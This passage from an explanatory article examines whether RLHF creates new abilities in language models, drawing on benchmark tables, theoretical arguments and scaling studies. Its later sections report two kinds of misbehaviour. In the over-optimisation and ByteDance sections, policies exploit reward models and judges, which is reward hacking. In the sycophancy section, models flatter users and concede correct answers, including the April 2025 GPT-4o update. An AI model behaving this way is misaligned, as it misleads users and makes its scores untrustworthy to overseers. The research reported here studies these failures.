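That last result is consistent with GPT-4's exam scores. RLHF helped a large model when nothing in the prompt showed it what to do, but the benefit disappeared when the prompt included examples that did. The gain therefore seems to come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They took models already fine-tuned on Python code and trained them with RLHF on ordinary conversations, which included very little code. On HumanEval, where models complete short Python functions that are then tested, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

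They also measured pass@k for the 52-billion-parameter model, choosing the best sampling settings for each value of $k$. RLHF improved the score at every value from 1 to 100. This counts somewhat against the view that RLHF only trades variety for reliability, since such a trade should help less as the number of attempts grows. But the improvements were modest, and the base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt contained a couple of code examples, so the ability seems to have been there before RLHF.

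The effect of size has several possible causes. Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. Their human feedback also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better. And their multiple-choice format, which listed the options in the prompt, helped large models and hurt small ones. So 13 billion parameters is not a general threshold, although the broad pattern appeared in both the language tests and the coding test.

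They also warn that benchmarks comparing the probabilities of fixed continuations can give misleading results for RLHF models, because RLHF makes some valid continuations very unlikely. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

### OpenAI's early models

*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran OpenAI's successive models through one set of tests with the same prompts, so the base model code-davinci-002 can be compared with two later versions: text-davinci-002, made with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, made with RLHF. The original GPT-3 is included as a reference point.

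| Test | GPT-3 (base) | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 (SFT) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.3 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| BBH (varied hard reasoning) | 39.1 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.1 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 53.6 | 84.9 | 66.0 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.0 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |
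| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 2.5 | 10.7 | 47.7 | 56.4 |

The comparison has 23 tests, excluding a toxicity measure. The SFT model scored below the base model on 17 of them. The RLHF model beat the SFT model on 20 but was still below the base model on 13. In this model family, most of the drop in scores appeared with supervised fine-tuning, and the RLHF model had recovered much of it.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar contrast, although with reinforcement learning on mathematics instead of RLHF. SFT lowered the average over six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. RLHF is therefore not responsible for every loss between a base model and a finished assistant. However, OpenAI has not disclosed the data behind its two models, so better data may explain part of text-davinci-003's recovery.

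The two large gains in the table are probably due in large part to format. Zheng and colleagues let each model write freely and then extracted its answer, so a base model that keeps writing after the answer can lose marks. On HumanEval, it also had no example to follow. The testing method can matter a lot. On DROP, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 in OpenAI's evaluation, but the tuned models scored much higher than their base models in this one. On LAMBADA, the tuned models scored lower than their base models. The task is almost exactly the one a base model trains on, and a model that has learned to reply to people is less likely to supply the missing word.

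Later versions continued to improve on some tests and decline on others. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the HumanEval score rose from 53.9 to 80.0, while the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 33.4 to 20.4. Zheng and colleagues call this a seesaw. The causes are unknown because OpenAI didn't publish what it had changed.

### A recipe from 2026

Chang and colleagues report test scores for each stage of Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, which ends with RLHF. The table shows some of the tests on which each reinforcement learning stage was meant to raise scores, plus one mathematics test on which the score fell.

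| Stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (expert-level science) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | IFBench (precise instructions) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General tool use | Tau2-Bench (customer service, retail) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding with tools | SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
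| Web search | BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

RLHF's gains were on the only test here in which a judge compares whole answers, which is what the reward model had trained the model to do well on. Scores on the other tests changed little. During the RLHF stage, IFBench went from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 went from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. Compared with scores from the search stage, which came immediately before RLHF, BrowseComp went from 37.2 to 37.1 and a verified set of expert questions stayed at 51.1. The largest drop was on Seal-0, a test with conflicting search results, from 54.0 to 51.4.

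Changes of this size are hard to tell from noise. In the team's main evaluation, the same finished model scored 76.9 on IFBench and 88.3 on AIME 2025. On each benchmark, the model's scores in the two evaluations differed by more than RLHF had changed the score.

In earlier attempts at this stage, Chang and colleagues used all the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset based on Anthropic's 2022 work, and the model got noticeably worse at coding, instruction following and other skills. They then dropped every record with a missing, empty or otherwise broken response, which cut the set from 112,052 records to the 75,815 used in the final run. Training used only the prompts, so the filter presumably helped by removing prompts that were defective or that the reward model could not score sensibly.

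Switching to a more varied dataset, HelpSteer3, did not solve the problem. Its requests were too complicated for the reward model, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The final run also reduced the reward for overlong answers and produced the released model after 29 iterations. InstructGPT had dealt with such losses by continuing to train the model on its old skills. Rufus-Air mostly avoided them by keeping RLHF short and limiting it to requests that the reward model could score.

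### Changing the base model

Replacing the base model has had a much larger effect than RLHF on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the GPT-Fathom comparison, MMLU scores rose by about 35 points from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. The later RLHF model scored about 5 points lower than code-davinci-002. OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model, before any RLHF, and it scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of scale, because the newer base models were also trained on different data, but they show how much of the improvement came before RLHF.

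The reverse comparison uses three models, Rufus-Air, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, that share a base model but had different post-training. When Chang and colleagues tested them in the same way, they scored 75.6, 73.9 and 72.4 on GPQA, and 76.9, 33.6 and 29.3 on IFBench. Post-training as a whole, of which RLHF is a small part, greatly affected how well the models followed precise instructions but had very little effect on how many science questions they could answer.

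When the prompt makes the task clear, RLHF itself usually changes scores on tests with right answers by only a few points. Whether scores rise or fall depends on the model's size, the training prompts and what the developers do to protect existing skills.

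## Why preference training mostly reweights what the model can already do

Three theoretical arguments help explain why RLHF adds so little to test scores when the prompt already makes the task clear. The first starts from the formula for the optimal policy, the second from the fact that training can reinforce only answers the model has sampled, and the third from how little information human comparisons contain. They rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

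### How large a lead a rare answer needs

Under the optimal policy, a rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when its reward is higher by more than $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the reward must be about 3.1 higher for an answer that starts 500 times rarer, and about 13.5 higher for one that starts $5 \times 10^{11}$ times rarer.

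Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 3.1 means that people prefer the rare answer in 96% of comparisons. A lead of 13.5 means that they prefer the other answer only about once in 700,000 comparisons, and no realistic amount of labelling could establish a preference that strong. This argument depends heavily on $\beta$.

| β | Lead needed if 500 times rarer | Share of comparisons won | Lead needed if 5 × 10¹¹ times rarer | Share of comparisons won |
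|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 96% | 13.5 | over 99.999% |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 65% | 2.7 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 53% | 0.54 | 63% |

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.02. At that setting, if 63% of people preferred one answer to another, the optimal policy would make it the more likely of the two even if it started out 500 billion times less likely. The penalty was therefore far too weak to confine the optimum to answers that GPT-3 gave reasonably often.

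Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula limits the policy to answers that the reference model gives some probability. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy then concentrates on the highest-reward answers among them.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of request can change its behaviour on others. This is probably why even raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not remove InstructGPT's alignment tax.

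After one round of RLHF, developers can also make the trained policy the new reference model and train again. If the reward stays the same, two rounds multiply each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which has the same effect as one round with half the $\beta$. If the answer that is $5 \times 10^{11}$ times rarer has a reward lead of 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, each round improves its odds by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and it overtakes its rival in the seventh round.

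Reweighting alone is a weak reason to expect RLHF to add no abilities. It does explain why a moderate preference can make an uncommon style of answer dominant. But the formula describes only the result of perfect optimisation, and in real training the model has to produce a rare answer before training can reinforce it.

### Accessible support

Under the formula, the only answers that training can never reach are those that start at zero probability, and a language model has none. Its last step is a softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, so every string of tokens has a positive probability too. In this strict sense, even GPT-2 could already produce every proof that fits into its context window.

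Li and Liu therefore replace mathematical support with "accessible support", the behaviours a model can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation works within this set, and capability creation enlarges it. Li and Liu distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | What the base model does | What improvement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that make it more stable |
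| Tail reweighting | Seldom succeeds on one attempt, but does within many | A reward that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Would have to get through a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Unsupported | Doesn't produce the behaviour at all | New information, such as more pre-training |

Most of what RLHF does for a chatbot probably belongs in the top two rows, since a good prompt alone achieved much of it. Tail reweighting is the easiest to mistake for a new ability, because a test score can jump when rare successes become common. Li and Liu recommend checking whether the base model also succeeds when given many attempts.

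The same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the examples come from a stronger model or a long search, imitating them can teach a model to produce something it would almost never have produced before. We therefore can't tell whether training created an ability just from knowing whether the method was SFT or RL.

Accessible support is less precise than the formula it replaces. It depends on the base model, the sampling method, the grader and the compute budget, and Li and Liu don't give a single way to measure it. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they credit the search, interaction or new information that accompanies the reward. That is reasonable, but it makes their position hard to refute, because someone can always find such a mechanism after a success.

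Measuring before training avoids this. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes sampling the base model as many times as the budget allows, counting its complete solutions, and setting the threshold for "accessible" before anyone sees the trained model's results.

### What the model never samples

PPO and GRPO raise the probability of high-scoring answers that the policy has just generated. An answer with probability $p$ appears on average once in $1/p$ attempts, which is 1,000 attempts for $p = 10^{-3}$ and a trillion for $p = 10^{-12}$.

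InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage sampled about 256,000 answers, or roughly eight per prompt. If the model had a $10^{-3}$ probability of giving an excellent answer each time, the run would produce about 256 of them. If the probability were $10^{-12}$, OpenAI would have to repeat the whole run nearly four million times to expect one. The weak KL penalty doesn't change this, because the reward model can only score answers that the model has sampled.

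Probabilities this small are normal for long solutions. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes ten steps in a row about once in 1,000 attempts and forty steps about once in a trillion. A better base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete forty about once in 68 attempts. More pre-training can therefore bring a long solution within reach of reinforcement learning even if it makes each step only moderately more reliable.

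*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this argument for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. Each prompt has exactly one right answer, a sequence of $N$ tokens with $k$ options for each, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else. If the base model gives the right answer a probability of $\alpha$, the number of answers that training has to check grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the base model is only guessing, $\alpha$ is $1/k^N$, so ten options and twenty tokens would require on the order of $10^{20}$ checks.

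The error over all prompts depends on how the base model does on the hardest ones. To get the error below 5%, for example, training has to succeed on some of the hardest 5% of prompts. If the base model does no better than chance on those prompts, then in the worst case no algorithm that sees only these final rewards can avoid needing an exponential amount of training. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, even with better pre-training methods, raising the base model above chance on those prompts takes roughly as many labelled examples as reaching the target error by pre-training alone.

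This is close to a formal version of the claim that post-training cannot replace scale, but it relies on strong assumptions. In practice, questions usually have many acceptable answers, training changes every layer, and typical problems can be much easier than the worst case. A small test on real models did fit the theory. On 500 mathematics problems, the post-trained Qwen3-8B was more likely overall to answer correctly than its base model, but both had an estimated zero probability of answering the hardest problems correctly.

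### Partial credit and stepping stones

The sampling argument assumes that the model learns nothing until it produces a complete success. If a checker approves or rejects each step as the model writes it, the model with a 50% success rate per step needs about two tries per step, or about 80 for all forty steps. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar result for their simplified model, where step-by-step rewards reduce the worst-case number of checks from about $k^N$ to about $Nk$. Ignoring shared factors, this reduces the earlier example from $10^{20}$ checks to a few hundred.

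RLHF falls somewhere in between. The reward model usually scores only finished answers, but its scores are graded, so a better failure can score higher than a worse one. Training can then approach a rare answer in stages. Suppose an excellent answer requires four changes, each with a probability of $10^{-3}$. The chance of getting all four at once is $10^{-12}$, so it would take about a trillion attempts. But if each change raises the score by itself, training can make the first one common before it has to find the second. Each change then takes about 1,000 attempts to find, for a total of about 4,000.

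The best argument for repeated rounds of RLHF is that after each round, developers can collect comparisons of the policy's newest answers and train a reward model that scores them more accurately. Ouyang and colleagues note that this cycle can continue indefinitely, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models.

The route works only if each intermediate answer looks better than the one before. This is usually true of style, because a slightly clearer answer is slightly better. It holds much less reliably for hard proofs, where an attempt with the right idea and a visible gap may well score lower than a polished attempt that is wrong throughout. The reward then pushes the model away from the solution.

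In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit on a single competition problem, which a 7-billion-parameter model initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, while training that also gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviours if the reward is detailed and accurate.

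The starting rate was too high to support that conclusion, however. At 3.9%, the original model had a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so the training made it reliably produce a solution it could already find. Clay and colleagues also tested a version of the model that they had first trained away from the solution, until it succeeded in none of 128 attempts. With partial credit, this version earned steadily more of the intermediate rewards but never reached the right answer. The result shows that detailed rewards can make elicitation much faster, but not that they can produce a solution the model never finds.

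### Combining known skills

A model might also reach a new ability by combining skills it already has. A complete solution can be extremely rare even when each part is easy, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the model lacks any of the individual skills.

Qu tested this on five-digit strings with two operations, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that required both, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, two of the models were still at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to an average of 47.6% on a single attempt.

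According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which may explain this. Those few successes were apparently enough for the model to start learning, and what it learned from them carried over to test problems it had never solved.

This weakens the sampling argument in one respect. A rule learned on one problem can work on another, so training doesn't need a success on every problem. If 64 attempts is a realistic limit, Gemma gained a new ability. But the other two models, which had mastered the same parts, gained nothing. When Qu gave them 100 worked examples of combined problems, they began to solve some on their own. Reinforcement learning then raised their single-attempt success rates from about 5% to between 31% and 45%.

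The rewards in both experiments were based on known right answers. In RLHF, a reward model would also have to score the rare success above the usual failures, which is harder when the answers are difficult for people to judge.

### The information in human rankings

The last argument concerns how much information human feedback can give a model. There are $K!$ ways to rank $K$ answers without ties, so one ranking carries at most $\log_2 K!$ bits, or about 18.5 bits for nine answers. With nine answers for each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 ranked prompts, the rankings would carry at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. With four answers per prompt, the limit would be about 19 kilobytes.

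GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). If the model had learned only one bit from each token, pre-training would still have supplied about 490,000 times as much information as the rankings could hold. The example replies that people wrote for the SFT stage contributed more than the rankings did, because a written reply contains much more information than a choice between replies. But 13,000 replies are still a tiny amount of text compared with GPT-3's training data.

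Real rankings provide even less information than the 76-kilobyte maximum. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why raters might split evenly between two answers. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters rarely notice, as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle factual error. The labels look the same in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores either way.

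In Xing's model, raters' choices depend on the true difference in quality multiplied by their attention. When attention is low, the information in each label falls with the square of attention. If one answer is better by 1 point, identifying it with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels at full attention and at least 325 at a tenth of full attention.

More labels don't help when labelers' attention differs between comparisons. Suppose answer A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. A's strengths are hard to notice, so it beats both B and C only 60% of the time, whereas B beats C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind scores B above A, because B's big win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

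Xing looked for related inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. A single score per chatbot fit the votes less well than chance would explain. The effect was small, about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for noise, and differences between users or prompts could also have caused it. Uneven attention may matter more for individual answers than for overall rankings, but these votes can't show that.

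### Preferences without amounts

A comparison also leaves out how much better the winner is. Suppose a model can solve problems either directly or carefully, with a lot of checking. On six problems out of ten, both solutions are right, and people prefer the direct one because it is tidier. On the other four, only the careful solution is right. If the model cannot tell in advance which kind of problem it faces, the comparisons favour the direct approach by six to four, even though it solves only six of the problems and the careful approach solves all ten.

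Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that losses of this kind can occur with any pre-trained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, even if the comparisons are unlimited, error-free and freshly collected. In the worst case, the best available policy outperforms the one learned from comparisons by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model has. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is one reason RLHF improved reasoning less than instruction following, since habits such as backtracking look untidy when they turn out to be unnecessary.

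Their proof assumes that post-training only teaches the model which of its existing strategies to use for each request, so it is not evidence that RLHF adds no abilities. Under this assumption, they show that RLHF may fail to bring out the best of what the model can already do.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) are more optimistic in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. They agree that preferences seem to contain less information than rewards, but prove that for a wide range of preference models, learning from preferences is little or no harder than learning from rewards. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In one case they study, people choose randomly, with probabilities that depend on the reward, so the frequency of each choice shows roughly how large the difference in reward is. In the other, preferences can follow any pattern, and the goal is a policy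 that no other policy beats more than half the time. The direct approach in the example above would meet that goal, even though it solves fewer problems.

### Can so few bits teach a new skill?

A small amount of feedback can sometimes be enough to teach a new behavior. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using 900 comparisons, which hold at most 900 bits, or 113 bytes. Most of the information came from the simulator, which responded to every movement according to the laws of physics.

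A chatbot in ordinary RLHF has no such simulator. It writes an answer and gets back a score, and nothing else in the process shows whether a claim was true or a plan would have worked. So the backflip result doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, and reinforcement learning may do more when a model can run code or use other tools that respond to its actions.

The reward model's score can reflect knowledge that the human rankings did not contain, because the reward model was also pre-trained. InstructGPT's reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. It could therefore give a low score to a false statement even if no labeller had ranked an answer on that subject. The 76 kilobytes limit only what the labellers' rankings added, and the policy could learn more than that from the reward.

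Counting the scores gives a rough limit on the rest. Even if all 16 bits of each 16-bit score were informative, 256,000 scores would carry about half a megabyte, or about seven times as much as the rankings. GPT-3's pre-training still used more than 70,000 tokens for each of those bits. Longer runs with more samples would raise the limit in proportion.

The reward model's knowledge could matter most when the reward model is larger than the policy. OpenAI trained its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the smaller model could in principle have learned facts or distinctions that only the larger one had picked up. A developer could use this to improve a small model without pre-training it for longer, but would first need a larger pre-trained model.

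## What happens when RLHF gets more data, compute or optimisation

Pre-training loss keeps falling as developers add parameters, data and compute. To replace pre-training, RLHF would also need to keep producing gains as developers scale it up. Researchers have tried optimising harder against the same reward model, collecting more comparisons, and enlarging the reward model and the policy.

### Over-optimisation

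Optimising further against the same reward model is the easiest option, because it needs no new labels. But it risks over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure starts to fall. Detecting this with human judges takes a lot of work, because they would have to judge new answers at every stage of every run.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined true quality as its score. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

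The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score then fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, best-of-n does best at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per request. The gain there is 1.25. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the gain at the peak and the value of $d$ at which it occurs.

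Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less exact near the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

Two kinds of error explain the shape. The first is random noise in the reward model's scores. Picking the highest-scoring answers favours those with errors that happen to raise their scores. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of each extra point of score reflects true quality, on average. This kind of noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it.

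The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps making its answers longer after this has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen overlong answers in other InstructGPT experiments.

One example uses a very small reward model, with 12 million parameters, and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado and its swirling debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

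With 30,000 samples, the winning answer described a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A single riddle is noisy evidence, but it illustrates that the gold model is an imperfect reward model too. The curves show how far another reward model's scores drift from the gold model's, but they don't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for all of them, while $\beta$ fell smoothly with size, so the policy could be optimised further before its quality dropped. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 was much better.

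The KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty. In this experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Adding a correction for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

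### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of $K$, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The derivation treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of $n$ draws beats the average by about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations, a margin that grows very slowly with $n$. Comparisons provide information only about the quality of the answers they cover. With $M$ comparisons, moving the policy more than about $\log M$ nats therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. For 300,000 comparisons, that limit is at most about 13 nats.

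Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse.

Taken literally, the formula means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by 40%. Multiplying the data by 500 again, to 150 million, would add another 22%. In pre-training, multiplying compute by a given factor removes about the same fraction of the loss above the floor each time. The two curves use different units, so they can't be compared directly, but the returns on extra preference data shrink quickly.

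This experiment used simulated labels and comparisons fixed in advance, and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. New comparisons of a trained policy's answers could be more useful.

### More prompts, samples and parameters

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to find out where extra compute helps. Their reward models learned from correctness labels in mathematics and programming as well as from preferences, so the results probably overstate how well RLHF from preferences alone would do on reasoning tests.

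The table shows a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 50.7.

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Using a reward model more than three times as large and four times as many answers added 1.3 points. On MMLU, the combination that used the most compute scored 69.4, down from 71.4 before RLHF. On AlignBench, which tests how well a model answers general requests, training with the smaller reward model gave better results. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data.

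More prompts didn't help much either. In runs with over 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but most reasoning scores improved quickly and then levelled off.

Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues saw the same tendency with two smaller policies. A stronger model has fewer mistakes left to correct, and a reward model much smaller than the policy may fail to detect them. RLHF therefore narrows the gap between small and large models slightly, but the extra 2.5 points make up for little of a 20-fold difference in parameters.

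In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million and got no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

Part of the reward came from a judge model that compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 for a tie. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, so they appeared to be better than the references. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references but contained patterns that led the judge to score them too high.

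They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and began training with mathematics and programming. A 150-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 35.4 on a hard test set, compared with 34.0 after ordinary training on the original prompts. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made results worse. Useful prompts seem to be scarce, and the rest give the policy more chances to exploit the judge.

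### Which judgements improve with scale

If the reward model is the bottleneck, training a much larger one on far more data might remove it. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using readers' votes as preferences. They then measured how well the models judged other kinds of text.

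| Judgement | Task | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Reject a well-written answer that is off topic, incomplete or contains a planted error | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Correctness | Choose the right answer in mathematics, programming or science | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, steady improvement at 72 billion |
| Taste | Predict which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | No lasting improvement at any size |

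Style is part of the problem with taste. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, which lowered its score on tests whose raters liked long answers. After a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most taste tests, but more data still didn't help. Raters also disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their preferences.

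The extra training on Stack Exchange data was still a useful starting point for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 human-labelled comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model chose the correct mathematics answer 77.2% of the time, against 69.9% for a model without the extra training. It predicted human preferences correctly 66.7% of the time, against 64.8%. With 800,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, the gains shrank to 3.7 and 0.8 points.

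Only the largest model, which also had the most pre-training, reliably improved at judging correctness. Improving RLHF this way uses more pre-training scale rather than replacing it.

### Sycophancy

Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reward some wrong answers, because people sometimes approve of them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

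To see whether human feedback encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

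They also tested whether Claude 2's reward model scored corrections of a user's misconception above persuasive answers that agreed with it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked the most convincing agreeing answers from 4,096 attempts.

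Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and reduced others under best-of-n sampling. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

Newer work also weakens the case that preference data is uniquely responsible for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly training examples matched a model's internal representation of sycophancy, and found that preference data did not consistently match it more than SFT data did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human feedback probably pushes models towards agreement on some topics rather than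 teaching them to flatter users on every topic.

That pressure can cause serious problems if developers give approval more weight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

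Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal. Like the paired comparisons in standard RLHF, these ratings reward approval.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well in trials. Those trials were very unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured the same short-term approval that had caused it.

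### Wrong answers that look right

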